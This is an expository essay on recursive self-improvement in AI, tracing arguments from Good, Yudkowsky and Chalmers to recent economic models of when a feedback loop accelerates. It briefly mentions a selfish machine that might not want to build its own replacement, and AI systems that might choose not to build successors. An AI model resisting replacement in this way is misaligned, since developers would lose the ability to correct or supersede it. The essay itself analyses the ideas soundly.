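# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what could drive the feedback loop and what could stop it

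## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. A language model that gets better at programming may well qualify, because developers build language models largely out of software, and the improved model can help build its successor. A chess program that gets better at chess does not qualify, because playing chess well doesn't help it build chess programs.

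The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was speculative. AI companies now do a version of it daily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. People disagree about how much follows from this. The modest reading is that AI is one more tool that makes engineers faster. The most dramatic is that each system will take less time than its predecessor to design a better one, until machines far exceed human intelligence.

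### From Good's argument to the seed AI

The dramatic reading goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this passage, including the the condition about control, in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

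Three years earlier, Good (1962) gave a plainer version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed starting with a machine that had only a small lizard's potential for intelligence. A machine with a human baby's potential would cost many times more, and one with the infant Newton's only slightly more than that. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. According to a note, Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had ever developed, which is a much weaker claim than growth without limit. His guess for the date was 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

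Good's argument assumes, without saying so, that the process repeats. Ord (2026) points this out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*: one AI must create a second, the second a third, and so on. Good's premises establish only that one better machine would be built. They leave open how much better it would be, how long the work would take, and whether the next step would be as easy as the last. Much of the modern dispute is about these questions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the loop.

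The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is newer than the argument. Nobody seems sure who coined it, but Cunningham and colleagues think it plausibly began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its dangers, citing *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", an AI designed from the start to understand and modify itself.

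The paper also draws a lasting distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In what Yudkowsky calls weak self-improvement, the improver stays the same while the material it works on grows. Human culture is an example, since knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but human brains have stayed roughly the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver smarter. An optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster, falls short of this because it applies a fixed set of routines and can make no further gains once it has used up the opportunities those routines can find.

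Yudkowsky expected a slow start. Human programmers would dominate the early stages, while the AI improved small parts of itself against simple measures that the programmers supplied. This describes current practice fairly well. His idea of a seed AI matches current systems less closely, because the best of them are not programs that an AI could read and improve.

### How developers build a model, and where an earlier model can help

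A current model is an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts. In pretraining, the program goes through vast amounts of text and adjusts the parameters so that the model better predicts what comes next. In post-training, developers make this predictor useful by training it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. They also let it attempt problems with checkable solutions and reinforce whatever produced the right ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this last method with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. Finally, developers wrap the model in a "harness", ordinary software that supplies tools, memory and a way of working through long tasks.

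The quality of a trained model depends on training compute (the computing power spent on the training run), data, and algorithms, which are the methods that turn compute and data into ability. Researchers find better algorithms by trying ideas on small models and using the results to decide what to try next. These experiments also use compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest.

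*Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. By one simple measure in Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with ten times the chips and ten times the efficiency has a hundred times the effective compute. Multiplying the two is a simplification because they are not independent. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues accept, shows that algorithmic gains have been larger for big training runs than for small ones, so some of the 700-fold gain might not have appeared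 if compute had not grown too.

A finished model can help at nearly every point in this process. It can write the training code, keep the machines running, carry out experiments that a researcher has specified, and grade another model's answers in place of people. It can also generate training data. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one method in which a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter selects among the attempts, and developers train the model on the selected ones. The model helps least in deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still trails them by a wide margin in choosing goals.

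A more capable model cannot produce chips by itself, although revenue from it can buy them. A feedback loop that improves only algorithms, training methods and code, on a fixed stock of chips, is a *software loop*. It could run much faster than a loop that has to wait for factories and power stations, which is why much of the debate is about software loops.

### Four claims under one name

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least four different things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion. Cunningham and colleagues give definitions that distinguish them.

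A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. Yudkowsky's post *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a friend who buys a $10,000 bond, collects $500 a year in interest and spends it. There would be a feedback loop if the friend bought more bonds with the $500 instead. This definition is broad enough to cover arguably most technologies, and AI has met it for a long time, since engineers use computers to design computers.

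Research is *automatable* if AI could, without help, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. People may still do the research, just as a railway may keep a driver in every self-driving train because of the law, the union or caution. Automation also doesn't determine how fast research progresses, because a laboratory with no people in it can still slow down as its problems get harder.

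*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps getting faster even when human staff, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. It is like a savings account whose interest rate rises with its balance. Even without new deposits, the account grows by a larger percentage each year. An account that pays a fixed 5% is not accelerating in this sense, because its growth rate stays the same even though its balance rises by more dollars each year.

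An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense of Cunningham and colleagues, is growth to infinity in finite time. Suppose a bank account's interest rate doubles whenever its balance does, and the first doubling takes ten years. The next takes five, then two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit within twenty years. If the rate instead rises by a fixed step at each doubling, the doublings take ten years, five, three and a third, two and a half, and so on, and the total time grows without limit. Growth still accelerates forever, but the balance never becomes infinite by any date. Ord stresses that models of AI progress often conflate these two cases. He also doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, since something would stop the real process first. More often, the term is used loosely to mean a very rapid, self-driven rise in capability.

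AI can speed up AI research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that each new model makes research 1.5 times as productive as the last one did, that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, and that twice the staff and chips do twice the research. If staff and chips stay fixed and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 16 and the one after that about 21. Progress slows even though every doubling comes faster than it would have without AI. If the company instead doubles its staff and chips each round, the doublings take 12 months, then 8, then a little over 5. From outside this looks like takeoff, but it lasts only as long as spending keeps growing. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback loop in current AI is also too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, though it is apparently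 strengthening.

### What counts as the "self"

Self-improvement in large frontier models usually means that a model helps to train a successor. The successor has its own parameters, so in that sense it is a different system. Researchers have also built programs that edit their own code, which is closer to what the term suggests. I. J. Good wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

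The "self" can also be a whole company. At a frontier developer, people choose the problems, models do much of the work, people check it, and the resulting model helps build the next one. If the company is the unit, the loop has clearly closed already, and the open question is how much each cycle adds. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states that this has not happened. Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. The broad usage seems better because it does not build the answer into the definition, but it also means that "recursive self-improvement is already here" can be true without being very significant.

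The choice of boundary also determines where judgement comes from. Salvaggio, who doubts that the loop can close soon, asks what the "self" is and observes that something must supply a signal that distinguishes better versions from worse ones. Inside a company, people can supply it. A model working alone needs an automatic substitute, and good substitutes exist mainly where a computer can check the answer. Salvaggio compares a closed loop without fresh input to a microphone placed too near its loudspeaker.

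Liu and colleagues draw much the same distinction as Yudkowsky's between weak and strong self-improvement, but more formally. They write one round of improvement as $X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k; \Phi_k)$, where $X$ is the thing that changes, $\Phi$ is the feedback about how well it works, and $I$ is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. $X$ may be the model, its harness or the environment in which it practises. If $X$ gets better each round while $I$ stays the same, the system improves but does not get better at improving. Liu and colleagues call the process recursive only if $I$ changes too.

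### Two yardsticks

Telling whether AI progress is accelerating requires a measure of capability that stays useful as models improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that models tend to max out single benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, within one to three years. It therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. When the same models have taken two benchmarks, their scores show which benchmark is harder. A chain of these comparisons can link models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

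ECI scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5, at its medium setting, 150. Using Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues find that, across models, ten times the training compute goes with roughly 15 more points. But the index has no unit of constant size. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* likens it to IQ, in that a higher score is better but the step from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily as large as the step from 150 to 160. This makes acceleration hard to identify, since a bend in the curve may come partly from how the index is scaled. The index also covers only what its benchmarks test.

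METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more tangible unit. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Anthropic's essay, the horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and the doubling time shortened from seven months to about four.

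A model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, so one could not leave it alone with such work and expect good results. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself works. The tasks come from software engineering and research, and METR (2026) acknowledges that the result depends on which tasks are included. The set also has too few hard tasks, so for Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, near the top of what its tasks could measure. Because somebody has already chosen and specified each task, the time horizon reveals little about how well a model chooses what to work on, which is where Anthropic still finds its models weakest.

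## Why software might improve faster than brains

A mind that ran on a computer could in principle change its own basic workings, whereas human culture has never changed those of the brain. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys what else such a mind could do that a brain cannot. The paper considers AI built from scratch and "uploads", hypothetical copies of human brains in software. But most of the advantages come from being software, so today's language models share many of them.

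### Software and brains compared

The largest difference is probably that software can be copied. A person takes two or three decades to become productive, and Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for a child's first 18 years in the United States. Developers train a program once. Each further copy costs only the hardware it runs on, and it starts with everything the original learned. When human experts die, most of their expertise is lost, and students need years to absorb what they wrote down or taught. Sotala suggests that digital minds could also install single skills that another had learned. With current models, this is harder than copying the whole model, because a trained network doesn't usually keep a skill in one separable part. Copies also compete for chips, and researchers disagree about how much the ten-thousandth copy would add.

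Speed is the most familiar advantage. A neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calculates that an ordinary processor of that year could carry out about $10^{14}$ sequential steps in a day. A conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would contain only about $10^{12}$ remarks.

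A large AI model needs a huge number of processor steps to produce a single remark. Yudkowsky accepts that the first advanced AI might think slowly even while using a large share of the world's computing power. So the figures show how much room there is for speed, but they are little help in predicting how fast any particular AI would think. Even a small speed advantage would add up, though. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10% faster would gain more than a month over a year.

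Much of the growth in computing power now comes from using more processors at once, which helps only where the work can be divided. If a fraction $f$ of a program's work can be split among $n$ processors, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of $1/((1-f)+f/n)$. With $f = 0.9$, a hundred processors make the program about nine times as fast, and adding more can never make it more than ten times as fast. The extra processors may still be useful, since they can solve a larger problem in the same time.

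A person cannot add brain tissue, and a species can evolve a larger brain only slowly. The human brain, which is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, uses roughly a fifth of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky doubts that the skull is a hard limit at present, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. A program, by contrast, can move to a bigger machine as soon as someone rents one. More chips let a trained network run faster, in more copies or for longer on each problem, but developers generally have to train a new network to get a larger one.

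Programmers can also read a program, edit it and keep the old version. As an example of how much editing can achieve, Sotala cites a benchmark problem in production planning on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms 43,000. This is a very favourable case, because the problem was well defined and anyone could check whether a new method was faster.

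Software may also improve faster because its versions are easier to test. A digital mind, or its developers, could make thousands of copies with a different change in each, test them all and delete the ones that got worse. Parents cannot raise the same child twice to compare different upbringings. Evolution compares variants, but a human generation takes about 25 years, so a thousand rounds take 25,000 years. A program that needs one day per test could complete a thousand rounds in less than three years.

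Evolution also searches blindly. Mutation and recombination produce variants at random, and those that reproduce better spread. Yudkowsky argues that if this process could turn an early hominid's brain into a human one in about five million years, designers with foresight should do much better, especially if each improvement makes them better designers. He adds that the fossil record doesn't look as though each advance took ten times as long as the one before. That evidence is suggestive at best, because Yudkowsky himself calls the record hard to quantify and thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger along the way, which could hide a rise in difficulty.

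### The Gödel machine

Testing can miss a fault that appears only later. A stricter alternative, which Sotala mentions, is to prove that a change is an improvement before making it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine on this principle in 2003 and named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how statements in a formal system can refer to the system itself.

A Gödel machine starts with a program for some task and a formula for scoring outcomes, such as the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, the scoring formula and its own complete code. While one part of the program works on the task, another part searches for a proof from these axioms that switching now to a particular new program gives a higher expected score than keeping the old program and continuing to search. When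 it finds such a proof, the machine overwrites itself with the new program.

The test compares each rewrite with continuing to search, so a rewrite that brings a small gain fails if the machine could expect more by waiting for a better one. The new program may also replace the proof search, so the machine can get better at improving itself, as in Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement. If the axioms are true, no rewrite can make the expected score worse.

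*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) notes that nobody had implemented the Gödel machine and that there were large practical obstacles to using it as a path to AI. One obstacle is that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, and a proof about a large program is likely to be long. A more basic obstacle is that most useful improvements have no proof. No one has axioms from which it follows that a new training method will produce a better language model, so researchers find out by trying it. Gödel's theorem also implies that some true statements about a program may be unprovable from the machine's axioms. A machine that requires proof cannot make any of these improvements, and it could easily keep its first program forever. Better automated theorem provers would help with the search but would not supply the missing axioms. Programs that do edit themselves rely on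 tests instead, so they have no guarantee that a change is an improvement.

### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

None of this is enough on its own for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the missing steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it.

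The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into software isn't obviously extendible either, since greater accuracy only brings the copy closer to the original brain. Chalmers argues that machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning. This part of the argument has held up well, as developers have made successive models more capable in these ways, by raising what the previous section called effective compute.

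The step from AI+ to AI++ needs a much stronger assumption, the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then after about 48 generations the latest system is a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also considers what happens if the gains shrink, so that a 10% increase leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, even if the sequence goes on forever.

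Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects the thesis to hold well enough. One reason is that small differences between designers can have large effects. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Another is that a designer can recognize a promising design quite different from the current one and move straight to it, even when every small change would make the current system worse. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people, or the AI systems themselves, might choose not to build successors.

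The argument applies to any ability that makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability, so it doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability is a plausible candidate, but an explosion in it would improve other abilities only if they were correlated with it. The loop also doesn't have to start at the human level. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes, in its list of the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections, the question of why that level should be special. Chalmers allows that a weaker system could start the process if it were good enough at design, though he finds it unclear whether such systems exist.

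The advantages of software mostly support the idea of a *speed explosion*, in which faster computers run faster designers, who then build still faster computers. Chalmers distinguishes this from an intelligence explosion, as does Hutter (2012) in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. Copying, faster hardware and quick tests all shorten the *generation time*, the time one round of the loop takes, but they give little reason to think that each round will bring as large a gain as the last. There is presumably also a limit to how short a round can get. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord expects the time needed to design and train the next model to reach a minimum eventually, however much AI speeds it up.

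### Why access to the code may not be enough

Many of the advantages in Sotala's survey assume that digital minds are easy to understand and modify, and Sotala says clearly that the advantages are smaller if this is false. It is largely false for trained networks, because nobody wrote their billions of parameters. Anyone with the file can change any parameter, but this is a bit like editing a genome. Biologists can change any letter, but they don't know which changes would make a person a better physicist. A model with access to its own parameters has much the same problem.

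Sotala asks whether general intelligence has a compact theory, as gravity does, or is a collection of separate tricks. If it is a collection of tricks, improvements may have to come one at a time. This would slow self-improvement but wouldn't prevent it, because developers already improve models they don't understand. They change the training code, the data or the harness, all of which people can read, then train or run the model and measure the result. An AI can do the same. But it couldn't find and fix faults by inspecting its own mind, an ability that was a large part of the original idea's appeal.

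Software makes changes easy to try, but the value of a trial depends on the quality of the proposed change and of the test. Even readable code doesn't make good changes easy to find. Suppose one proposed change in a thousand helps, and a test takes one machine an hour. A thousand machines then find about one improvement an hour. If later only one in a million helps, the same machines need about six weeks per improvement. Errors in the tests make this worse. A test that wrongly passes 1% of useless changes lets through about ten of them for every good one in the first case, and about ten thousand in the second. Rolling back to an earlier version helps only if someone notices the fault, preferably before the next version is built on it.

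### Chollet's objection: intelligence needs a world

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, attacked the whole idea in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet calls intelligence "situational" because a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He also argues that human intelligence is stored largely in civilization, and that people are now limited by their environment rather than their brains. If he is right, improving the brain alone shouldn't do much.

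Some of the supporting arguments in Chollet's essay, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, are weak. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that this is a trivial fact about random problems and has no useful implications for the limits of AI. A commenter in an online discussion of the essay similarly argues that AI would only have to outperform people in this universe, which isn't random. Chollet also argued that people of extraordinary intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary results, but Aaronson offers von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples. The fact that humans don't recursively improve themselves is also poor evidence about software, because the case for software begins with changes that humans can't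 make to their own brains.

The point about culture is better, but it doesn't support only one side. Yudkowsky had considered a version of it four years earlier. Perhaps humans outdo chimpanzees mainly because they crossed a threshold once, when language allowed knowledge to accumulate, and AI cannot cross that threshold again. He answers that culture needs able individuals, since chimpanzees who could pass on everything they knew would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He also thinks it unlikely that such a young species has already crossed every threshold of this kind. A language model starts within human culture, because it learns from a vast amount of human writing.

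Chollet's point that the environment is a bottleneck is harder to answer. Yudkowsky agrees that doubling the speed of all astronomers would mostly make them more frustrated about telescope time. But he argues that in most fields the limiting factor is the researchers rather than the instruments, since many laboratories shut down overnight so that their researchers can sleep. AI research lies somewhere in between. Its experiments run on computers and need no telescope or growing season, but they still take time and chips, so a model that generated ten times as many ideas would soon create a backlog of experiments.

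### Thorstad's objection: the growth needs evidence

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the further claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary and that its advocates haven't given strong enough evidence for it. Rapid growth often slows. For example, a well-known model from 1960 extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

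Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains stay proportionate over many rounds. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

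Thorstad's other main target is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, also a philosopher, treats the speed of improvement as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

*Optimization power* is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, and *recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose a system does its own design work, so that optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, $I$. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though possibly quite slowly. If recalcitrance falls as $1/I$, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to $I^2$ and becomes infinite in finite time. In Bostrom's example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

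Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance is that if a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, as Moore's law and better software might suggest, then each unit of progress must be getting easier. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since keeping chip density doubling took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also argues that a chip's capacity is not the same as intelligence. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This is a good reply to Bostrom's historical argument, but it doesn't show that recalcitrance must rise in AI research.

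Thorstad also argues, less convincingly, that intelligence grows much more slowly than its inputs, because exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But the usual measure in chess and Go, the Elo rating, is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale, which already makes capability indices hard to interpret, is therefore a problem for arguments on both sides.

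Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, physical limits and ideas that get harder to find. These are good reasons to think that growth will stop somewhere, but they don't show where, and Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. Progress could still accelerate as problems get harder, because AI systems that do research also add to the research effort. Whether it does depends on whether that added effort is large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

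Defenders of the hypothesis have replied partly by claiming less. *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought and a co-author, argues that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for safety. It also defends strong growth, with a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning. The talk abstract *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what models can do in ways that matter for safety. Claiming less seems reasonable, because a tenfold gain in a year would matter a great deal even if growth then levelled off, and Thorstad's arguments are mostly about growth that continues far beyond that.

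The comparison with biology supports this weaker claim fairly well, since it gives good reason to expect faster cycles and easy copying of whatever works. It doesn't show whether the gains compound. In Chalmers's unfavourable example, where each gain is half the last, a system that completed a round every day instead of every year would improve 365 times faster but still level off about 21% above where it began.

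## Mathematical models of when a feedback loop accelerates or fades

Gains compound only if AI adds enough research effort to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists had an equation for that difficulty long before anyone used it for AI. Cunningham and colleagues build their model by adding AI's contribution to that equation.

### Jones's equation for ideas

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research turns into new technology. For AI it becomes

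$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is its increase per year, $L$ is the amount of research labour, and $\delta$ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

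Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate, $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.6 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by about a third every time efficiency doubles. Even with no duplication ($\lambda = 1$), a company would need about 1.5 times as many researchers after each doubling to maintain the same growth rate.

The rest of the model uses *elasticities*, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. If $Y = X^{a}$, the elasticity of $Y$ with respect to $X$ is $a$. In Jones's equation, the elasticity of $\dot{A}$ with respect to $A$ is therefore $1-\beta$. Progress with a fixed staff would accelerate only if that elasticity were above 1, meaning that past discoveries made new ones easier. It is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so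 Jones's loop fades unless something else strengthens it.

### Adding AI to the loop

AI adds a second path from efficiency back to research. Better algorithms make models more capable, even with the same training compute, and more capable models find better algorithms faster. Write $C$ for capability, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ for the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and so on. If efficiency rises by 1%, capability rises by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent, and each percent of that raises the rate of improvement by $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$ percent. So the elasticities along a path multiply, while separate paths add up. The total elasticity, $E$, is

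$$E = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

and Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is $E > 1$. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is $\dot{A}/A$. When $A$ rises by 1%, the bottom of this fraction rises by 1%, so the growth rate goes up only if the top rises by more.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the self-feedback term, $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$, is 0.4, as it is when $\beta$ is 0.6. Suppose also that 1% more efficiency brings 0.5% more capability, and that 1% more capability speeds up research by 0.8%. Then $E$ is $0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.8$, and the loop fades. If 1% more capability sped up research by 1.6% instead, $E$ would be 1.2 and progress would accelerate, even though ideas would be getting harder to find just as quickly.

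The result doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability. Measuring capability as $C^2$ would double $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ and halve $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$, so their product would stay the same.

Jones's equation also implies that full automation isn't enough to make progress accelerate. In a version that Ord describes, AI does all the research, so research labour is the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses them. Substituting this for $L$ raises the exponent on $A$ from $1-\beta$ to $1+\lambda-\beta$. Progress then accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the exponent is 0.9 and progress still slows down.

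This version describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour rather than in intelligence. Ord thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming smarter whenever that was the better use of their time.

### What the exponent means for doubling times

If $E$ stays constant, efficiency $A$ improves at a rate proportional to $A^{E}$. To double, efficiency has to rise by $A$, which takes a time proportional to $A/A^{E}$, or $A^{1-E}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1-E}$ times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

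| $E$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At $E = 0.8$ each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Although this loop fades, progress never stops, and efficiency still improves a thousandfold in 20 years. At $E = 1$ growth is exponential. At $E = 1.2$ each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

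In this equation, any constant $E$ above 1, even 1.001, gives infinite growth in finite time. So the model cannot represent growth that accelerates forever but remains finite at every point in time.

### Ord's objection: each round takes time

The infinity depends on the assumption that every improvement, however small, immediately starts helping with the next one. In reality, developers have to design, train and deploy a model before it can help, so the gains come in steps. Each step lasts one generation time, a term Ord takes from the study of populations and epidemics.

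If each round takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite after ten years, however large the gains are. The same holds if the rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before then. As in the bank account examples, infinitely many rounds fit if each takes half as long as the last, but not if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on.

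Ord proves that capability grows to infinity in finite time if and only if infinitely many rounds of improvement take a finite total time and capability eventually passes every level over those rounds. Adding one unit of capability per round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough to keep the total time finite, but no gain per round is large enough if they don't.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described a loop in 1985 that would meet both conditions. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research that keeps this going. After the first doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. For this to happen, every part of the work would have to speed up, including the construction of chip factories, and each doubling would have to be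 no harder than the last.

A shrinking doubling time does not show that capability will become infinite at a finite date. If an AI's capability starts at 2 and squares every year, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. Capability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the average doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and then about six weeks. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but capability is finite at every date because each squaring takes a full year.

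Growth like this lies between exponential growth and growth to infinity in finite time. In the continuous equations, it occurs only in a narrow range of cases, such as $\dot{A} = A \log A$, where the growth rate rises with the logarithm of $A$. This might happen if $A$ were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew. The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured the same equation, partly because it avoids infinity. Ord argues that once there is a minimum generation time, this in-between growth becomes the default form of acceleration. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth rate would be rising, but that wouldn't imply that capability would become infinite by some date.

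Ord expects a minimum because the fastest loops cover only a little of the work. An AI can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but harnesses are a small part of what makes a model good at research, so the gains would probably run out soon if nothing else changed. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

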